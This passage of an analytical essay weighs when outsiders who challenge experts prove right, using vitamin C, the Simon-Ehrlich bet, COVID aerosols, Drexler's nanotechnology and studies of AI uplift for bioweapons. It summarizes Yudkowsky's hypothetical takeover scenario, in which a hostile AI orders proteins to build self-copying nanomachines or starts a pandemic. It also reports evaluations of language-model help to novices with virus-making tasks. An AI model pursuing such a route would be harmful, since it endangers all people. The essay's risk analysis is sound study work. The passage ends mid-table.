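Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for explaining how atoms bond. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning use his later campaign for vitamin C as an example of an expert going beyond his competence. In 1970 he told the public that taking a gram or more a day would prevent most colds. Medical experts replied that the body excretes most of such a dose and that the trials did not support him. A 2013 review pooled 29 trials with over 11,000 participants and found that regular doses did not prevent colds in most people, although they shortened adults' colds by about 8%. In a few trials of marathon runners, skiers and soldiers under extreme strain, those who took vitamin C had about half as many colds.

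Pauling's claims about cancer were more serious. In 1976 he and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported on 100 dying cancer patients who had received about 10 grams of vitamin C a day. These patients seemed to live more than four times as long as 1,000 similar patients from old hospital records. But Cameron may have judged his patients untreatable at an earlier stage of their disease than the comparison patients, which would have made them appear to live longer even if the vitamin did nothing.

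The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital and research centre, ran a trial that avoided this problem. Its doctors randomly assigned patients with advanced cancer to vitamin C or a placebo, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking which. In 1979 they reported that half of the 123 patients had died within about seven weeks and that the vitamin made no difference. Pauling objected that most had previously had chemotherapy, which he said had weakened their immune systems. The Mayo doctors then treated 100 patients with advanced bowel cancer who had not had chemotherapy, and in 1985 they again reported no benefit. Pauling then objected that patients had stopped taking the vitamin when their tumours grew.

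One difference that did matter was how patients received the vitamin. Cameron had begun by injecting it into a vein, which raises its level in the blood far higher than pills can, while the Mayo patients only took pills. A later trial of 442 patients in China added vitamin C injections to chemotherapy for bowel cancer and found that they did not delay the disease's progression. In 2024 a trial with only 34 pancreatic cancer patients reported that injections nearly doubled survival. Injections may yet help some patients, but that would not support Pauling's claims for the pills he recommended to millions of healthy people.

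### Paul Ehrlich, Julian Simon and five metals

Ehrlich, a biologist who studied butterflies, became famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968), which warned that population growth would outrun food and other resources. Economists usually answered such warnings by arguing that scarcity raises prices, and high prices lead people to look for new supplies, waste less and find substitutes. In 1963 the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse had reported that most American raw materials had become cheaper to extract since 1870.

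The economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet, described in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). In 1980 Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten and notionally bought $200 of each. If their total price, adjusted for inflation, rose by 1990, Simon would pay him the difference. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

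Simon was also lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses 38% of the time. When Our World in Data compared each metal separately by calendar decade, each man would have won about half the time.

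Prices over a century are a better test of the two men's views. Our World in Data found them roughly flat since 1900, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. The choice of end date matters here too. Kirchner calculated in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than in 1900, although Simon would have been clearly ahead for the first 99 years. Ehrlich might have done better on the bet in another decade, but the widespread famines he predicted did not come, and food supply per person has grown.

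### Aerosol scientists and the World Health Organization

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus travelled mainly in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, and it advised people to wash their hands and keep their distance. In July, Lidia Morawska, a physicist who studies particles in air, and Donald Milton, a physician who studies how viruses spread, published an appeal supported by 239 scientists. They argued that people were also inhaling much smaller droplets, which can drift across a room, and that buildings needed better ventilation.

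The WHO's advisers had reasons to doubt that the virus was airborne. Most infections happened at close range, and each infected person passed the virus to two or three others on average, compared with 12 to 18 for measles, which everyone agreed was airborne. And researchers had often failed to grow live virus from air samples. Aerosol scientists replied that floating droplets, like cigarette smoke, are thickest near their source, so close-range infections were consistent with airborne spread too.

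Medical guidance treated 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) as the size above which droplets quickly fall. Physics gives a very different figure. In still air, a small droplet falls at a speed of:

speed = *ρgd*² ÷ (18*μ*)

Here *ρ* is the density of water, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *d* the droplet's diameter and *μ* the viscosity of air. A 5-micron droplet falls at about 0.76 millimetres per second and takes 33 minutes to drop 1.5 metres. A 100-micron droplet takes about five seconds. Aerosol scientists and a historian traced the 5-micron limit and concluded that it came from tuberculosis research, where it marked the particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Medical writers had apparently confused this limit with the size above which droplets fall quickly.

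Much of the other evidence came from outbreaks. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State in March 2020, 53 of the 61 people present fell ill, which is hard to explain if the virus spread only in droplets that fall within two metres. Researchers later grew live virus from hospital room air sampled nearly five metres from a patient. In 2021 the WHO accepted that people could catch the virus by inhaling it across a room, and that December it called the virus "airborne", 21 months after denying that it was. How a virus travels through air is a hybridized question, and the physicists, though outsiders to infection control, were the experts on part of it.

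### What separated the successes from the failures

| Challenger | What they brought | Assumption that failed | Who had made it | Time until settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin | A calculation from the Earth's heat | Heat moves through the interior only by conduction | Kelvin | About 45 years |
| Wegener | Evidence from several fields | Sunken land bridges explain the shared fossils | The field | Almost 60 years |
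| The Alvarezes | Measurements of iridium | A gradual decline in fossils means a gradual extinction | The field | 11 years to the crater, 30 to the review |
| Pauling | A comparison with old patient records | The two groups of patients were alike | Pauling and Cameron | 9 years |
| Ehrlich | A forecast from population growth | Supply could not keep up with demand | Ehrlich | 10 years for the bet |
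| Aerosol scientists | Droplet physics and studies of outbreaks | Droplets over 5 microns quickly fall | The field | Under 2 years |

In all three successes and all three failures, the side that was wrong relied on a largely untested assumption. Such assumptions are easier to see afterwards, but people can look for them during a dispute. Perry found Kelvin's weak assumption 12 years before anyone dated a rock, by asking what the calculation took for granted. He could not prove that the Earth's interior flowed, but he could show that Kelvin's answer depended on whether it did.

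New measurements also helped outsiders, especially when the results were hard to explain in any other way. Palaeontologists' own theory had not led them to expect the iridium. Cameron also had new data from his patients, but a flawed comparison could explain his results. Kelvin used more mathematics than the others, but he had little information about the Earth's interior, on which his estimate of its age depended.

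Making a checkable prediction did not distinguish the outsiders who were right from those who were wrong. Pauling and Ehrlich both made one, and both were wrong. Such predictions still help everyone else because they settle disputes, and the disputes without a quick test went on for decades. Fame did not distinguish the two groups either, since Kelvin and Pauling were wrong despite being at least as eminent as Luis Alvarez, who was right.

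Six cases are too few to establish any of this. Suppose each case had an even chance of having some irrelevant trait, such as a challenger over 50. The trait would perfectly separate the three successes from the three failures one time in 32. Someone who checked 20 unrelated traits would have a 47% chance of finding at least one that did. The pattern of untested assumptions is more believable than most because there is a clear reason it should matter, but it needs testing on disputes that were not chosen for their fame.

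### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

Three successes in six cases don't show that outsiders are right half the time, since people remember disputes partly because of how they ended. Quartz, for example, ran a slideshow of discoveries that scientists rejected before accepting them, including Wegener's, so it listed only dissenters who turned out to be right. Yudkowsky likewise admitted to cherry-picking the Bank of Japan example. Failed challengers are usually remembered only if they were already famous, like Kelvin and Pauling, or if the failure makes a good story, as with Ehrlich's cheque.

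An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose outsiders make 1,000 challenges, of which 20 are right, and historians remember half of the right ones but only one in 200 of the wrong ones. Historians will know of 10 successes and about five failures, so the success rate will look like 67% when it is really 2%.

Inside Science's *Scientific Consensus Is Almost Never Wrong — Almost* (2015) says that people who challenge conventional wisdom are usually wrong. This is probably true, but the article gives no count. A proper count would start with a record of challenges from the time they were made, such as every paper in a set of old journals that rejected its field's main view, and follow each one for several decades. Nobody seems to have done this across the sciences, and the available data cover only related questions.

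One of these is how often science abandons ideas it once accepted. Philosophers who expect today's theories to fail often cite a list of 12 discarded ideas, including phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi objected that the list was not a random sample. He drew 40 theoretical ideas at random from reference works on chemistry, physics and the history of science, and judged that scientists still accepted 32, had abandoned three and were debating five. Even a truly random sample of this size would be consistent with a true share of abandoned ideas between about 3% and 20%. Modern reference works also leave out many forgotten failures, so the true share may be higher. When scientists do abandon an idea, the person who refuted it often worked in the same field.

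Vickers (2022) goes further in *What is future-proof science?*, arguing that no scientific claim has ever been overturned once at least 95% of a large, international and diverse community would call it a fact. The rejection of Wegener's theory of continental drift is not a counterexample, because drift always had supporters in Europe and the southern hemisphere, whatever most Americans thought. However, anyone defending Vickers's claim against an overturned consensus could say that the community had not been diverse enough. The standard is also so strict that few of the disputed claims about advanced AI could meet it. It gives a good reason not to challenge the theory of evolution, but gives little guidance on a view that 70% of a field holds.

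Climate science has the nearest thing to a count of how often dissenters are right. Rasmus Benestad and colleagues tried to reproduce 38 papers that rejected the consensus on human-caused warming. They found flaws in the methods of all 38, according to Quartz's *There is still scientific research that says man-made climate change is a myth*. According to Sustainable Brands, they also noted that many of the papers' authors were new to climate science. The team chose papers that had attracted attention, so the 38 were not a random sample of dissent. Even if they had been, finding none that held up would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 8%. One team member, Nuccitelli, presents the work in *Here's what happens when you try to replicate climate contrarian papers* as a test of whether today's dissenters resemble Galileo, so the team were not neutral judges.

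Success rates probably differ widely between fields. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* argues for judging each field's risk of error separately, using medicine as its example. Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in a leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. About 40% contradicted the practice, and 38% supported it. Doctors are more likely to test practices they already doubt, so this does not mean that 40% of medicine is wrong. But it suggests that a challenge to an untested medical practice has much better odds than a challenge to the existence of atoms.

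### What a promising sign is worth

The success rate matters because a challenge can look promising and still be very unlikely to be right. As an illustration, suppose that one challenge in 50 is right, and that a favourable sign, such as a new measurement the field cannot explain, appears in 60% of right challenges and 10% of wrong ones.

| Out of 1,000 challenges | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
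| Sign appears | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Sign does not appear | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 110 challenges with the sign, 12 are right, or about 11%. The sign is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds that a challenge is right by six, but those odds start at 1 to 49. Without the sign, the chance falls to about 0.9%.

Someone who knows the story of the iridium layer may easily misread the 60% as the chance that a challenge with the sign is right, because nobody tells stories about the wrong challenges that also had a puzzling measurement. That chance depends just as much on the starting rate as on the sign, as the next table shows for challenges with one, two or three signs of the same strength.

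| Share of challenges that are right | One sign | Two signs | Three signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40% | 80% | 96% |
| 1 in 50 | 11% | 42% | 82% |
| 1 in 200 | 3% | 15% | 52% |

An outsider can therefore overcome a low starting rate by collecting several kinds of evidence, as the supporters of drift eventually did with fossils, rocks and magnetic stripes. The later columns are correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that a wrong challenge with one sign is no more likely to have the others. Often the signs are not independent. For example, a faulty instrument can produce a surprising measurement and then make a prediction based on it appear to come true. If the second sign always accompanies the first, a challenge with both still has only an 11% chance of being right.

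## Were chemists and physicists right to doubt self-replicating nanomachines?

Chemists usually make a substance by mixing ingredients in a liquid or gas and letting the molecules collide at random. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that tiny machines could instead hold reactive molecules and press them together at a chosen spot, as a factory arm fits a part to a car. This is called mechanosynthesis. A machine that could build almost anything this way might also build a copy of itself, and that possibility brought Drexler's proposal into the argument about AI.

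### Drexler's factory and Yudkowsky's bacteria

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), written for general readers, imagined small mobile "assemblers". His *Nanosystems* (1992) made the technical case for a design less like a living thing, a desktop factory in which conveyors, motors and rigid arms join molecules into larger and larger parts. According to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Drexler thought each device could perform over a million operations a second and a factory could finish a one-kilogram object in less than three hours.

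Copying matters because a single device would build far too slowly. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One device placing two atoms at a time, a million times a second, would need about 800 billion years to assemble it. To finish in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need 2.5 million billion devices. If the devices could double in number every 10,000 seconds, which is Drexler's figure for how fast production could expand, one device could multiply into that many in about six days.

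Drexler warned in 1986 that replicating machines could threaten life on Earth. He has since said that they could not spread out of control by accident, because someone would have to design them to do it. A hostile superintelligence could design them that way. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky described what he considered a lower bound on what such an AI could do. In his scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins. They form a crude nanofactory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, enter people's blood and kill everyone at once.

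### Smalley's objections

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. In an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he named two problems, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He argued that to control a reaction, a machine would have to hold every atom near the site, and there isn't room for that many fingers. The atoms would also stick to the fingers. According to the summary that ran above his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, such machines would "never" arrive.

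Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains that letter and three more. Drexler said he had never proposed fingers for handling single atoms. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules in cells, do precise chemistry without such fingers.

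On the comparison with enzymes, Smalley wrote that enzymes work in water, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and that living things do not make crystals of silicon, steel or aluminium. Drexler's machines would have the same limits if they used enzymes, he argued, and if they worked in a vacuum they would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

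Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Instead of relying on water and random motion, as cells do, they would hold two molecules in the right position to react and keep them away from everything else they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, a designer could change the position, the molecules or the groups of atoms around them, or choose a different product. For well-chosen reactions, he expected errors to be as rare as in a computer's switches.

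In the last letter, Smalley compared pushing molecules together to make them react with pushing a boy and a girl together to make them fall in love. A reaction has to follow a particular path through the possible arrangements of many atoms, and a simple push will usually produce the wrong reaction. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was "very, very short". He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about nanobots.

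Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley was also too strict about water, since the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis works outside water. But his last objection was a good one, because Drexler had shown that designers could vary the conditions of a reaction, but not how many reactions would then work. Smalley had not shown how many would work either, and he treated Drexler's failure to supply a working method as an admission that none existed.

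### A committee that would not guess

Congress had asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, could be used to manufacture materials and devices. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of American nanotechnology research, concluded that it could, up to a moderate level of complexity. The committee that carried out the study also chose to consider a broader question, closer to Drexler's proposal, of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but concerned devices that nobody could yet build, and that few experiments had been done on the central ideas. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, which turned out to be right, and to studies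 of space elevators, which nobody has built.

The committee also explained that a calculation can show that a structure would be stable, and so could exist, without showing how to make it. The committee concluded that no one could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such factories might eventually reach, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

According to GiveWell, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But GiveWell noted that the society's report covered the subject in only two pages, which seemed to be about the mobile assemblers of the first book. GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether the factories were possible, and most of the people it interviewed thought some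 version might be.

The physicist Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham observed in GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014) that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well, so a poll of the field would have counted many people who had not examined the question. For an outsider in 2006, deferring to the committee meant holding no confident view, which is what Lewis recommends when experts are divided.

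### Two carbon atoms on diamond

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who followed Drexler, tried to turn the idea into a research programme. Their Nanofactory Collaboration planned to build diamond structures atom by atom, run many tools in parallel, and have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The group chose diamond because its atoms form a very stiff framework.

The first step was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Because a machine this small cannot grip and release the pair, it has to bond the pair to a tool, bond the pair to the surface, and then pull until the bond to the tool breaks. In one simulation, the Collaboration modelled a tool with the carbon pair attached to two germanium atoms. Pressing the pair against the surface released about 3 electronvolts of energy, so that step should happen easily. Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind required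 about 5 electronvolts, which was more than it took to tear the pair back off the surface. The germanium tool failed in four of five simulated attempts, and a silicon version failed every time.

A later paper simulated the same basic step in more detail and found that the germanium tool placed the pair every time, where the first paper had predicted mostly failure. The first paper also found that two tools could fuse if their tips met, or pull hydrogen atoms off each other. Smalley was wrong to describe the machine as having sticky fingers, but getting the carbon to leave the tool was a real problem.

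Moriarty, a sceptic, agreed to test the idea in a laboratory. The physicist Richard Jones's blog, Soft Machines, had published Moriarty's long correspondence with a supporter of Drexler about whether mechanosynthesis was feasible. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Moriarty had pointed out in 2005 that nobody had done even the simplest step, removing one hydrogen atom from diamond. The Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that he had won a five-year British government grant of £1.53 million for the first experiments.

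His team abandoned diamond after about ten months. Their atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very sharp tip, produced only a few images, and these were too blurred to show whether an atom had moved. The main difficulty was the tip. A researcher working on silicon can repair a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pressing it into the surface, but the team working on diamond had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. Good diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare than silicon ones. The team switched to silicon, where they used the tip to flip pairs of atoms between two positions by force alone.

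This problem did not appear in the simulations, because they started with a perfect tip above a perfect surface. The team never got far enough to test the reaction, so the failure does not show that mechanosynthesis on diamond is impossible.

In 2014 Moriarty told GiveWell that mechanosynthesis was probably feasible for a fairly narrow set of materials, and that silicon looked more promising than diamond. He optimistically estimated that researchers might be able to build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, though slowly and in tiny numbers. He thought general-purpose nanofactories were much further away.

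### Silicon in 2026

The work has since moved to CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. In 2026 they reported placing carbon on silicon, as Moriarty's forecast would suggest. They inverted the usual microscope arrangement. Three-legged molecules stand on one silicon surface, each holding a pair of carbon atoms, and a second silicon surface with a flat tip comes down to them. An iodine atom caps each carbon pair to keep it from reacting before the researchers need it.

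In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed these molecules against bare silicon. The carbon pair moved to the silicon in 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others the molecule tore out a silicon atom instead. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) first covered the silicon with hydrogen, then removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go. This raised the success rate to 93%. They drew an X from 18 carbon atoms and made four-atom chains by adding a second carbon pair to some of the pairs already placed.

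The last column of the table shows how errors add up if nobody corrects them.

| Operation | Successes | Success rate | Chance of ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | 0.2% |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared, hydrogen-covered silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% | 51% |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% | 76% |
| Extend one of two neighbouring pairs to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 43% |
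| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | 18% |

A builder would need an error rate below about 7 in 10 million to have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. It could be less accurate if it could find and fix mistakes, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom from one of their patterns.

These experiments partly support both sides of the debate. On bare silicon, a simple push produced the wrong result almost half the time, much as Smalley expected. But the researchers needed neither an enzyme nor water, and they improved the results by changing the surface and the tool, as Drexler had said a designer could. When Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom in their molecule with carbon, the new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. The experiments cover only a few reactions, however, so they don't yet refute Smalley's prediction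 that the list of workable reactions would be very short.

The machines are still nothing like a nanofactory. The carbon experiments took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the researchers moved the surfaces together in tiny steps, taking an image after each. The company hopes to sell the technology and does not publish its underlying data, so other laboratories will need to repeat the work. Work on diamond is further behind. *Bottom up fabrication of scalable room temperature diamond* (2025) proposed a procedure for placing single defects precisely in diamond and listed the obstacles to carrying it out.

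### Can intelligence replace experiments?

People who worry about superintelligence can reply that Moriarty's team was a handful of people working on one surface for ten months, while a far more capable AI could think about the problem for the equivalent of thousands of years. It could also choose a different material. Evolution produced bacteria, which are self-copying molecular machines, without any foresight, and human engineers have made materials that no living thing produces. A designer able to combine self-copying machinery with such materials might find machines that neither evolution nor human engineers could.

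Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI to predict the shape into which a protein folds. Critics doubted that an AI could do this, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold did it accurately for many proteins. AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, whereas the two 2026 papers describe a few hundred attempts to place carbon on silicon. An AI can get much more out of existing data than people do, but there is very little data on mechanosynthesis to learn from.

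An AI could try to calculate the answers instead. The equations of quantum mechanics describe these reactions, but no one can solve them exactly for more than a few particles. Storing the state of ten electrons, using only ten points for each of their 30 coordinates, would take 10³⁰ numbers. Chemists therefore use approximations, above all density functional theory, which tracks how densely electrons fill space instead of following each one. Its usual form requires computing that grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so a system ten times larger takes about a thousand times as much.

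The approximations also have errors, often around a tenth of an electronvolt, which can be larger than the differences that matter. When Cowie and colleagues pulled their tool away, either the carbon–germanium bond to the tool or the carbon–silicon bond to the surface could break. A calculation on small model molecules gave strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the carbon–germanium bond and 5.139 for the carbon–silicon bond, which suggested that the carbon would stay on the tool. In the experiment, it nearly always went to the surface. A fuller simulation did show the carbon moving across, but someone relying on the simpler calculation would have expected failure.

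Limits on computing apply to any designer, but a better designer might work around them. It could find more accurate approximations, or choose reactions in which the bond meant to break is so much weaker than the others that a rough calculation is enough. Blue and colleagues did something similar when they replaced germanium with carbon. They expected the stronger bond to make their tool better at removing silicon, and it was. A designer's model may still lack some facts about real surfaces and tools, but we can't tell from physics how many experiments the designer would need.

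The number of experiments matters more than the speed of thought. Suppose a project would take people 30 years, of which 24 are laboratory work. An AI that thought instantly would still need 24 years. If it could also learn enough from a tenth of the experiments, it would need 2.4 years, and running them in parallel would shorten this further. AI is already starting to do some of the laboratory work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that moves individual molecules. Chemists can say which experiments people have needed so far, but how many an AI could skip depends on both chemistry and AI, and nobody has a good estimate.

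Yudkowsky's AI would not begin with a microscope, either. It would begin with proteins, which is also the route Drexler prefers, so Moriarty's trouble with diamond is only indirect evidence against it. Proteins have their own problem, because they are floppy and heat makes them shake. The typical size of this movement is:

movement = √(*kT* ÷ *s*)

Here *T* is the temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and *s* is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves by about 0.02 nanometres (billionths of a metre). An arm a hundred times floppier moves by 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. For this reason, Drexler expects the first machines to work with larger building blocks and to help make stiffer machines later. Jones, who favours research on soft materials,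 doubts that soft machines could lead to hard ones.

### From diamondoid bacteria to a pandemic

The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" made the dispute harder to follow. Yudkowsky seems to have coined it in 2021, and a search of the scientific literature would have found nothing. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small hydrocarbon cages, while Drexler's followers use it for almost any strong, stiff material. The machines would not be bacteria in the biological sense. The critic Émile Torres called the idea "patently ridiculous" and used it as a reason to dismiss AI risk, although the danger does not depend on the name or even on the material.

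Yudkowsky appears to have dropped the phrase by late 2023. In his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI starts a pandemic before it invents microscopic factories. If a chemist showed that the factories were impossible, part of the story would be wrong, but the AI might still have taken control without them. Nanotechnology does not appear in Carlsmith's chain of claims.

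A reader who finds that one route doesn't work should become at least a little less worried. Suppose someone believes that an AI would have ten independent ways to kill everyone, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 65%, and ruling one out lowers this to 61%. But if the same person proposed all ten, one failure may also be a reason to trust that person's judgement less. If the reader then halves the other nine chances to 5%, the overall chance falls to 37%.

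If Yudkowsky was wrong about nanotechnology, how much to discount his other claims depends on why he was wrong. In 1999 he guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, so he has overestimated its progress before. That is a good reason to discount his engineering forecasts. It has less bearing on whether an AI would want power, which experiments on diamond surfaces can't settle.

### Which claims chemists can settle

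"Self-replicating nanomachines" covers several claims, and splitting them up shows how far chemists' and physicists' authority extends.

| Claim | What would settle it | State of the evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A tool can place carbon atoms at a chosen spot on silicon | Repeated experiments | CBN Nano Technologies has done it |
| A tool can do the same on diamond | Experiments with clear enough images | Moriarty's team could not get far enough to test it |
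| These tools can build a large machine | Much lower error rates, or reliable repair | They cannot do so yet |
| Some stiff, artificial machine can copy itself from raw materials | A working machine would prove it, but failed attempts would not disprove it | Unknown |
| An AI could invent such a machine within a few years | Knowledge of both the chemistry and the AI's abilities | Unknown |

Chemists and physicists were right to doubt that diamond nanofactories were close, and Moriarty was right about which material would work first. An outsider should defer to them on the first three claims. Smalley went too far when he said "never", because his arguments covered only particular designs. On the fourth claim, a chemist's doubts should lower an outsider's credence, but the National Research Council's refusal to predict is still the best guide to how confident anyone can be.

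The fifth claim needs a separate estimate, and it cannot be more likely than the fourth. If an outsider gives the fourth a 30% chance, and thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI could invent such a machine quickly if one is possible, multiplying the two gives the fifth a 6% chance. A chemist could reasonably dispute the 30%, but has no special authority over the 20%. Neither figure covers an AI that redesigns living bacteria or viruses, which already copy themselves. Biologists are the experts to ask about that possibility.

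## How have biologists' judgements about engineered biological threats held up?

Biologists know how hard it is to make a virus in a laboratory, and many doubt that a chatbot could teach a terrorist to do it. People in AI safety often reply that these doubts rest on an outdated idea of what AI can do. Biologists themselves helped raise the alarm about a different danger, mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Some of the scientists best placed to make such organisms now say that nobody should create them.

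### Skill that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, has made the best-known case that a lack of it keeps biological weapons out of most people's reach. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued from the history of the American and Soviet programmes that having the right information and expertise did not guarantee success. Success also depended on things that are harder to copy, such as how a programme organised its work. Both states had far more money and staff than any terrorist group. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also had money and some trained members, but its biological attacks failed, and it killed people with nerve gas instead.

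She expects AI to change this less than many people fear. In George Mason University's (2024) summary of her view, new tools leave the barrier in place because using them takes new kinds of expertise. Others who share her view point out that people made similar predictions about DNA synthesis and gene editing, but that skill remained the main obstacle.

AI safety researchers reply that a language model, unlike a written protocol, can coach a novice by answering questions. For example, a novice can show the model a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. None of the historical programmes had a tutor like that, so their failures are weaker evidence about whether novices with one would fail.

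Some biologists also think the barrier was never as high as it looked. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) wrote *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, drawing on their and their colleagues' combined 60 or so years of laboratory experience. They argue that “tacit knowledge” groups together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. A beginner can learn basic hand techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. About 7,500 students, including some still at school, enter an annual competition to engineer living things, so the basic skills can't be rare.

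Jia and colleagues add that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Much of their case depends on this claim, but outsiders can hardly check it because SecureBio could not safely publish the route.

### Tests on paper

In the first experiments, participants planned an attack but did no laboratory work. In a RAND exercise described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 small teams drew up plans, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. Specialists judged how workable the plans were and found no significant difference between the two groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear 64% of the time if the chatbots made no difference.

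Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against treating this result, and a similar one from OpenAI with 100 participants, as conclusive. With 15 teams, one unusually able group can change the average substantially. The chatbots also refused some requests, so the exercise partly tested their safeguards. Late that year, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and called much of it speculative or methodologically weak, but concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk.

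RAND then published the opposite view, so anyone deferring to it had to choose which of its researchers to believe. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

Later studies of written tasks have mostly contradicted the sceptics. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked people without scientific training to write instructions for recreating a virus. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report*). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the model group would have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes another trial, in which novices did eight sets of biology tasks on a computer and those with models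 were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, noted that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions (METR, 2026).

All of these results are consistent with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that good instructions are not enough. Testing that claim requires people to do the work in a laboratory.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

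The research group Active Site ran the largest such test in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' biological safety filters were switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

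Participants received training only in safety and in how to use language models. They were given a goal for each task and had to work out the method and materials themselves. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus.

| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
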